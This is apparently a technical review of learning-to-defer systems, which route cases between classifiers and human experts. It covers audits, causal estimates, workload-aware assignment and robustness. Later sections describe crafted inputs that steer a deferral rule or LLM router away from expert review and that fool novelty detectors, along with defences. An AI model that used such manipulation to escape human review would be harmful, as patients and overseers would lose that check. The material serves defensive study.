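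Small monthly audits can reveal a slow rise in the error rate if the team combines their results. In a cumulative sum, the team adds each month's errors, subtracts a reference value and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. With 160 readings a month, the reference could be 9.6, halfway between the 8 errors expected at a 5% error rate and the 11.2 expected at 7%. The total stays near zero at the lower rate and climbs by about 1.6 a month at the higher one. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies the same technique to a fairness measure to catch sustained drift that a single comparison would miss.

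Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. An alarm with a 3% chance of going off by mistake each month has a 31% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on a method that limits this risk over the whole life of the system, however often the team looks. The alarm goes off when

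lower bound on average error since launch > upper bound on error before launch + tolerance

The method reacts slowly to a late change because it averages over the whole period since launch. If the rate jumps to 15% after a year at 5%, the average takes three months to reach 7%, even without sampling error.

Their own contribution is to get more out of the audit by having a second model label the unaudited cases. In its simplest form, the estimate is

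error rate by the second model's labels on unaudited cases + (error rate by true labels − error rate by the second model's labels) on audited cases

Suppose experts find 8 errors in 160 audited scans (5%), while the second model's labels imply 12 (7.5%), including all 8 real ones. On the unaudited scans, the labels imply an error rate of 8%. The corrected estimate is 8 + 5 − 7.5 = 5.5%, with a margin of about ±2.5 points, compared with ±3.4 from the audit alone. If the second model had caught only 6 of the 8 real errors and added 6 false ones, the margin would be ±3.5 points, no better than the audit alone. The full method can give such labels less weight.

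### Estimating what deferral changes

An audit measures the classifier's errors, but a manager may also want to know how deferral has affected accuracy. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) compare deferral to a medical treatment whose effect differs between patients. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the expert answers and one if the classifier does. The effect of deferring a case is 1 if only the expert would be right, −1 if only the classifier would be right, and 0 otherwise. The effects a team can estimate depend on which answers it records.

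If the classifier also answers the deferred cases in the background, the team has both answers for each one. The average effect of deferring these cases is then the expert's accuracy on them minus the classifier's, which also appears in the earlier formula for system accuracy. The team can calculate this difference for any group of patients. It doesn't show whether experts would have done better on the kept cases, because no expert reads those unless they are audited. Audited cases have both answers, so the team can use them to make that comparison.

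Sometimes the classifier's answers to deferred cases are missing, for example because its owner won't disclose them to an outside auditor. Comparing experts on deferred cases with the classifier on kept ones would then be misleading, as the deferred cases are usually harder. Palomba and colleagues instead use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. If the rule defers every case whose score reaches the cut-off, then

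effect at the cut-off = expert's accuracy just above it − classifier's accuracy just below it

For example, if the radiologist is right on 79% of scans just above the cut-off and the classifier is right on 84% of those just below, deferring borderline scans lowers accuracy on them by about 5 percentage points, and the team should defer fewer. When consultation is free and unlimited, the effect of deferring them on accuracy should be near zero at the best cut-off. If a shortage of experts has forced the cut-off higher, the effect will be positive and will equal the accuracy that one more reading would add.

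The method assumes that the system's accuracy and the experts' accuracy would both change smoothly across the cut-off. This fails if experts take extra care over cases they know the system has deferred, or if someone manipulates scores to put cases on one side. Warning signs include a jump in the number of cases or in patients' ages at the cut-off, or a jump in accuracy at an artificial cut-off where cases on both sides are handled the same way. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the assumption holds. The estimate also applies only near the cut-off, so it can't show how well experts would do on the cases the system keeps with most confidence.

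Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets, and analysed the most accurate one for each dataset. When the system deferred only 10% of cases, the effect of deferring those cases was 26.5 points for CIFAR-10H photographs and 29.5 for tweets that might contain hate speech. When it deferred every case, both effects fell to 1.9 points. On galaxy images, the effect was negative once the system deferred more than about 30% of cases, and the small positive effects at lower rates were not statistically significant.

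On chest X-rays, deferring 20% of cases improved accuracy on the deferred men by 26.2 points. The effect for women was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that deferral helped men but not women, but that conclusion would need a direct test of the difference between the two groups.

The estimates at the cut-off were much less precise. On the synthetic data they changed from negative to positive around the deferral rate with the highest system accuracy, as the theory predicts, but most estimates on real data were not significant. All the tests used random splits, so they show how to measure the effect of deferral but not how that effect changes under shift.

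### When too many cases deserve review

Shift tends to raise the number of cases that deserve review while the number of experts stays the same. In the three-region example, ideal routing would have raised the deferral rate from 20% to 50%. If experts can read 2,000 scans a month and the rule defers 5,000, the backlog grows by 3,000 a month. Content moderation has an even tighter limit. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

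Using more labelled data to set the threshold for deferral can free some expert time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a system in which one AI model judges pairs of answers and passes uncertain pairs to a stronger model. Setting the threshold with 384 labelled pairs instead of 96 cut the median share passed on from 32% to 13%, and reduced the risk of being more than two points less accurate than the stronger model from 5.2% to 2.9%. Extra audit labels might also let a hospital choose a less cautious threshold, though the test involved no human experts.

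### Assigning cases under workload limits

When experts can't read every case, choosing the best expert for each case separately can lead to fewer correct answers. Suppose two analysts each have time for one case. Analyst 1 has a 95% chance of being right on case P and 90% on case Q, and analyst 2 has 90% on P and 60% on Q. Giving P to analyst 1 leaves Q to analyst 2, for an expected 1.55 correct answers. Giving P to analyst 2 and Q to analyst 1 raises the expected number to 1.80.

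Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solve this problem for a whole batch of cases, such as a day's fraud alerts.

1. Train a classifier to estimate the probability of fraud.
2. Train one model of the whole team, which takes a case and an analyst's identity and estimates the chance that this analyst will be right. It needs only one analyst's answer per training case.
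3. In both steps, weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong, so that an expensive mistake counts for more.
4. For each batch, enter the number of cases each analyst can take. An optimiser then finds the assignment with the highest total chance of being right, within those limits.

Since the limits enter only in step 4, the team can change them when someone is ill without retraining anything.

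The researchers tested the system on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated analysts. In each of six scenarios, they ran 25 variations in which the classifier and each analyst handled about a tenth of the alerts. The other learned method trained a separate model for each analyst and sent each alert to the highest-scoring analyst who still had time. The table gives the average penalty per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1.

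| False-positive rate of the alert model | Cost of a false accusation | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Rival learned method | Alves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

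The method had the lowest average cost in every scenario, but in the first scenario it beat random assignment in only 14 of the 25 variations. In that scenario, the learned estimates ranked the analysts' chances of being right no better than guessing. The competing method modelled the analysts and assigned cases differently, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. As in Pearson's tests, the simulation generated analysts' answers from the true label.

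Alves and colleagues point out that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that person's measured accuracy will fall. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases. Randomly dividing the audit sample among analysts would serve the same purpose.

The method learns analysts' abilities from old data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most workload-aware methods do the same. Its own method instead learns abilities during operation, under long-run capacity limits.

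### Deferring to a congested expert

A fixed limit per day ignores the cost of waiting. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, introduced earlier for its pessimistic updates, deferred cases join a queue. The system defers a case only if

cost of an error × chance that the classifier is wrong > cost of a review + extra waiting cost the case adds to the queue

The small waiting cost mentioned earlier was 0.03 per case per round, compared with 1 for an error and 0.25 for a review. The expert had a 0.35 probability of finishing a case in each round. If b cases are already waiting and no more will arrive, deferring another has an expected total cost of 0.25 + 0.03 × (b + 0.65) / 0.35.

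| Cases already waiting | Cost of deferring one more | Defer if the classifier's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

Deferring a case can cause more delay when more cases are still to come, because they may have to wait behind it. When the queue is long, the system therefore keeps cases that it would defer on a quiet day.

A synthetic test with somewhat different costs measured how accuracy depends on expert capacity. The classifier alone was right 68% of the time.

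| Chance that the expert finishes a case each round | System accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 84.5% |
| 60% | 90.7% |
| 80% | 96.0% |
| 100% | 99.4% |

The researchers also compared two versions of their less pessimistic rule on 50,000 medical exam questions. One took the queue into account, and the other ignored it unless it was full. When the expert had a 20% chance of finishing a case each round, the queue-aware version had a regret of 36, against 8,605 for the other. When the expert finished every case immediately, both had a regret of 42.

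These results assume that experts are always right and that the mix of questions never changes, so they don't test a surge caused by shift. If experts can be wrong, the deferral rule should use the difference in accuracy between expert and classifier instead of the chance that the classifier is wrong. Suppose that on one type of case the classifier is right 60% of the time and the expert 90%. Deferring then prevents an average of 0.30 errors per case, slightly less than the deferral cost of 0.31 even with an empty queue, so the system should keep the case. A rule that assumed a perfect expert would defer it, because it would put the reduction in errors at 0.40.

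Lykouris and Weng allow the mix of posts and the number of reviewers to change over time. They explain that fixed thresholds cause long delays when borderline posts are common and leave preventable mistakes unreviewed when such posts are rare. When the possible harm of each type of post is known, their basic rule admits a post for review if the weighted expected loss that review would avoid exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The system therefore becomes more selective about a type of post when many of that type are waiting.

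### An operating procedure

A team can combine audits and workload limits as follows.

1. For every case, record the inputs, the classifier's answer and score, the versions of the classifier and rule, the cut-off and the time. For deferred and audited cases, add the expert's identity, answer and waiting time. Add the correct label and its date when it arrives. For audited cases, also record the probability of selection, which the team needs for weighting.
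2. Run the classifier on deferred cases too, without showing its answers to the experts.
3. Draw the audit sample at random and reserve expert time for it. If the team cancels audits whenever the queue is long, it loses its measurements just when a shift may be under way.
4. Fix the thresholds for action in advance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls explicit reporting of such thresholds essential.

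The following thresholds suit a hospital that audits 160 kept scans a month, normally finds a 5% error rate and will tolerate at most 10%.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| 14 or more errors in the audit | Audit another 400 kept scans and compare scanners, age groups and confidence levels |
| 24 or more errors in the audit | Stop automatic answers for the affected group, or for all scans if there is no clear pattern |
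| Deferred scans wait longer than is clinically safe | Add readers, and read first the scans on which a reading is expected to prevent most harm |
| The effect of deferral at the cut-off is clearly negative | Defer fewer borderline scans |
| The deferral rate leaves its usual range | Look for new kinds of scan and check accuracy before changing the rule |

The audit would find 24 or more errors in only 3% of months if the true error rate were 10%, and in about 95% of months if it were 20%.

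Labels may arrive too late for these checks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates current performance without labels, so that engineers can decide whether to switch to a fallback and warn people who rely on the predictions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to look for signs of deterioration. These methods can justify a temporary switch during an audit but cannot replace the audit, because both can miss concept shift.

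The right fallback depends on whether the classifier or the experts are still reliable on the affected cases. If only the classifier has failed, experts should take over all of these cases, starting with the most urgent. If only the experts have failed, the classifier can keep the cases until other experts are available.

If both have failed, changing the deferral rule won't help much, and the system should stop giving final answers on those cases. The team then needs better evidence or a safer default. A hospital could repeat a scan on the old scanner, order another test or ask a specialist centre. A bank could hold an application until the customer supplies more documents. If the decision can't wait, a senior person should choose the action that would do the least harm if wrong, and record that the usual evidence was unreliable.

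Expert capacity also limits the fallback. Sending 3,000 scans a month to pairs of radiologists takes 6,000 readings, three times what the experts in this example can manage. The hospital therefore has to arrange outside help, or decide which scans can wait, before it needs the fallback. Before restarting automatic answers, it can test the repaired system on a fresh random sample from the affected group. Ten errors in 200 scans would be good evidence that the true error rate is below 9%.

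## Protecting the deferral rule against manipulated inputs

Small deliberate changes to an input can alter whether the model or an expert handles it, and can make the system keep a case that should go to an expert. Natural shift, such as that caused by a new scanner, changes images for reasons unrelated to the deferral rule, so a test at one hospital gives some idea of what will happen at the next. Someone who manipulates an input chooses the change for its effect on the rule. A rule can therefore do well on average, and even on randomly corrupted images, but still fail on deliberately altered ones.

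Manipulating the input usually doesn't change the best decision for the case. If the change is too small for a person to notice, a radiologist will read the scan about as accurately as before, so the reasons for deferring the case are at least as strong.

### How robust training works

A deferral rule with several possible answerers gives each one a score and picks the highest. If the radiologist scores 1.6 on a scan and the classifier 1.0, altering the scan can change the decision only if it shrinks the gap by at least 0.6. More generally, Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a classifier's label can flip only if the gap between the top two scores is at most √2 times the size of the change in the list of scores. The same inequality holds for any deferral rule that picks the highest score, so a designer can protect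 the rule by widening the gaps or by making the scores change less when the input is altered.

Two studies train deferral rules to do both. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, fix the classifier and train only the rule. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, train both together. Around each training input x they define a neighbourhood of slightly different inputs. In the image tests, no pixel value could change by more than about 3% of its range. The loss for choosing answerer j is then

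−log s(j | x) + ν · max over x′ near x of ‖D_j(x′) − D_j(x)‖

Here s(j | x) is the softmax share of answerer j, and D_j(x) lists the gaps between j's score and every other score. The first term is the ordinary surrogate with the scores divided by a constant ρ. The second term penalises the largest change in the gaps anywhere in the neighbourhood, with weight ν. If the radiologist's lead of 0.6 could fall to −0.2 nearby, the penalty would be 0.8ν. If it could fall only to 0.4, the penalty would be 0.2ν and the radiologist would get the scan throughout the neighbourhood.

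The penalty discourages scores from changing quickly between similar inputs, which is a drawback when two such inputs need different answerers. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that a similar trade-off exists for a two-label classifier that may abstain. Greater robustness lowers its ordinary performance, however the designer chooses the cases on which it abstains.

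Training also takes longer, because the system searches the neighbourhood separately for each possible action. By the formula in the one-stage study, a pass through the data with 13 actions and 10 search steps for each takes 131 times as much computation as usual.

### What the consistency guarantees cover

Both studies prove consistency for a worst-case version of the deferral loss. The two-stage study gives a bound for sufficiently flexible models. If the classifier's error is within ε₀ of the best possible and the deferral rule's surrogate loss is within ε₁ of its minimum, the worst-case deferral loss is within ε₀ + 0.69ε₁ of its own minimum.

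This guarantee is relative to the best available rule, so if even that rule routes badly under manipulation, a well-trained one may too. The proof covers only changes inside the chosen neighbourhood and, like other consistency proofs, only the training distribution. It also assumes that the model family is flexible enough to keep the scores well separated, and in the same order, throughout each neighbourhood.

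The worst-case loss overstates the harm an attack can do. In the one-stage study, it adds up the costs of every action that some nearby input could trigger. If small changes to a skin photograph could produce any of three wrong labels, the loss counts three errors, although the patient can receive only one diagnosis. The rule that minimizes this loss may therefore not have the lowest error rate under a real attack.

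The consistency theorems also do not guarantee the robustness measured in the experiments. They concern a loss that is hard to minimise, so the researchers train on the penalised loss above, which they prove is an upper bound on it when ν is large enough. On CIFAR-100, the proof requires ν to be at least 1, but the experiment used 0.01. On CIFAR-10, it requires about 3.5, but the experiment used 0.002.

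### Results when the classifier is fixed

In the two-stage test on CIFAR-100, the rule chose among a classifier and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its assigned classes and guessed on the others. The third expert was assigned only five of the 100 classes. The table gives system accuracy.

| Test images | Standard rule | Defended rule | Chosen answerer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
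| Unchanged | 72.8% | 67.0% | – |
| Changed to disrupt routing | 17.2% | 49.8% | – |
| Steered to the classifier | 61.1% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Steered to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Steered to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% | 45.1% |
| Steered to expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% | 5.8% |

Montreuil and colleagues assume that the manipulation affects only the deferral rule, so the classifier and the experts answer as they would have on the original images. All of the lost accuracy therefore comes from misrouting.

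The defence helps a great deal, but when changes to the images disrupted routing, the defended rule was less accurate than the classifier alone, which would have been right on 61.0% of the images, changed or not. On unchanged images, the defended rule beat the classifier alone by 6.0 percentage points, about half the standard rule's lead of 11.8.

The defence is worthwhile only if people manipulate enough of the inputs. If a share q of images are of the disruptive kind, the standard rule's accuracy is 72.8 − 55.6q and the defended rule's is 67.0 − 17.2q, so the defended rule is more accurate when q exceeds about 15%. Above 35%, never deferring would be more accurate than either rule, provided the classifier itself withstands the changes. This calculation counts every error equally. A hospital might accept the defended rule's lower accuracy at a much smaller q if mistakes on manipulated cases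 did the most harm.

### Results when both parts are trained together

In the one-stage study, manipulated inputs can change the classifier's label as well as the routing. The experts for CIFAR-10 were three neural networks, each trained on part of the data and right on only 36–39% of images. For the skin lesions in DermaMNIST, the simulated experts were right 85% of the time on three of the seven classes and guessed on the rest.

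| Test images | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, defended | Skin lesions, standard | Skin lesions, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.7% | 75.6% | 83.4% | 81.8% |
| Changed to cause errors | 27.5% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 71.1% |
| Steered to a random action | 19.8% | 68.7% | 27.1% | 80.7% |

The defence lowered accuracy by 7.1 points on unchanged CIFAR-10 images but by only 1.6 on unchanged skin lesion images. By the same calculation as before, it raises overall accuracy when people manipulate more than about 22% of the CIFAR-10 images or 4% of the skin images. The cause of the difference is unclear, since the networks, experts and penalty settings all differed.

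In both studies, altering inputs to steer the standard rule toward a particular action sometimes hurt it more than altering them to do as much damage as possible, so the search for the most damaging changes missed the worst ones. True worst-case accuracy is therefore lower than the values in the table's second row for the standard rules, and it may be lower for the defended rules too.

The evidence has other limits. No person answered any of the cases. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the experiments did not test natural shift. They also did not test changes larger than the permitted range, and a new scanner can alter an image far more than that.

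### Measuring how many cases fail to reach an expert

Accuracy may not reveal the most worrying failure, in which the system almost stops deferring. When the manipulation steered CIFAR-100 images to the classifier, the standard rule's accuracy fell by 11.7 points, a small drop compared with the other results. But the system was almost as accurate as the classifier alone, which suggests that it deferred very few images. The one-stage study's random targets can't isolate this failure either, because only three of the 13 possible actions on CIFAR-10 were deferrals.

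An object detection test in the two-stage study raises the same doubt about a defended rule. The rule scored 39.0 to 39.7 under manipulation, while the main model alone scored 39.5. These scores could mean that the rule withstood the manipulation or that it left almost every input to the main model.

A robustness test should therefore also report

wrongly kept share = cases due for an expert that some permitted change makes the system keep / all cases due for an expert

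A case should go to an expert if its group meets the earlier break-even rule for deferral, or if policy requires a review. When no changes to the inputs are allowed, the measure gives the deferral rule's ordinary misses, meaning the cases it should have sent to an expert but didn't. Any increase over that baseline when changes are allowed comes from manipulation.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 test scans should go to a radiologist, who is right on 85% of them, compared with 60% for the classifier. The deferral rule normally leaves 20 of the 200 to the classifier by mistake, but small changes to the scans can raise that number to 150. The rule's error rate on these scans then rises from 10% to 75%, but system accuracy falls by only 130 × 0.25 / 1,000, or about 3 percentage points, if the classifier's own answers do not change.

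The tester should also report the opposite failure, as the number of extra expert readings that manipulation could cause. Standard measures of robustness handle such rejections badly, because some count every rejection as an error and others don't penalize a system for rejecting an input after even a tiny change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) makes the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the change. For a deferral system, the natural penalty is the expert's time plus any error the expert makes.

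A search can miss harmful changes, so the measured share of inputs that have one is a lower bound. The test should also cover the whole system at once, including any novelty detector, because a manipulation that causes the rule to make a wrong decision may also go undetected.

### Novelty and consistency checks

A novelty detector may miss a tiny alteration to a familiar scan because the scan still looks familiar. Attackers can also mislead the detector directly. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) note in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that leading detectors are highly vulnerable to manipulation. A novel input can pass as familiar and miss expert review, or a familiar one can pass as novel and waste an expert's time.

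Their remedy is to score many copies of the input with random noise added. The detector uses the median score and gives extra credit to plausible inputs whose scores vary little between copies. This improved AUROC under manipulation by up to 40 points over earlier methods, though more noise made the detector worse on unaltered inputs. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) offers firmer but narrower protection. It calculates an upper limit on the classifier's confidence in a given novel input after any permitted small change.

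Confidence can be a misleading signal when inputs have been manipulated. When Kalita and Singh used it to separate clean images from manipulated ones, its AUROC was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so manipulated images tended to receive higher confidence scores. They also tested a consistency check, which had an AUROC of 0.83. It makes six mild changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and measures how much the prediction changes. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images would catch about 38% of manipulated ones. At that threshold, a hospital with 10 manipulated scans among 10,000 would catch about four of them and review about 500 clean scans.

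Manipulations designed to pass this check could evade it, but they then succeeded much less often. The check also helped with natural noise, but not with other kinds of shift. On clean images, it was worse than confidence at finding errors. It therefore makes more sense as an extra reason to defer than as a replacement for the deferral rule.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for caution about claims that a detector is robust. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly classifies every input within some distance of the original. It can then be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half as large. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches for a nearby input that the detector accepts and uses the label given to that input. The search is too slow for practical use, but it shows that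 such a classifier exists. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Later tests broke many of these detectors.

The theorem counts rejecting an unaltered input as an error. A deferral system can partly avoid the theorem's constraint by sending more ordinary cases to experts, if the experts have time to read them.

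### Random audits and mandatory review

Unlike with these checks, altering the input cannot affect the chance of a random audit of kept cases if the selection ignores the input and the rule's score. But the audit is better at measuring widespread manipulation than at stopping a particular case. A hospital that audits 2% of kept scans will miss any given manipulated scan 98% of the time. If manipulation adds 50 errors to 8,000 kept scans in a month, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.6%, which an audit of 160 scans cannot reliably detect.

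Mandatory review is a stronger safeguard for the cases where a mistake would do most harm. The system sends every case in a category to an expert, whatever the deferral rule's score. No experiment in learning to defer seems to have tested this safeguard directly, but if the category comes from a trusted record, such as the reason for a patient's referral, changing the image cannot remove the case from that category. The expert should read the case without seeing the classifier's answer, because the manipulation may have changed it.

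The closest published advice is about routing queries between language models. *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns that manipulated queries can send a router to a costlier, weaker or less secure model, and notes that defences must be cheap because the purpose of routing is to save money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) advises basing routing on information the application controls, including a fixed list of safety overrides. Text written by the user should not be able to relax the rules.

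Mandatory review protects only the chosen categories, and it takes expert time. Suppose 500 of 10,000 monthly scans fall into one of these categories and the rule already defers 100 of them. Reviewing the other 400 would add 20% to the work of radiologists who read 2,000 scans a month. A hospital whose radiologists have less spare time could choose a narrower category, or require review only when the classifier would rule out a dangerous disease.

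*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* points out that when a router learns from its own past decisions, someone who can submit many inputs may also be able to bias later versions. To limit this during retraining, a team can check where its training cases came from and keep a fixed test set that outside users cannot influence. Before each release, it can measure the wrongly kept share on that set and reject a new rule that raises it.
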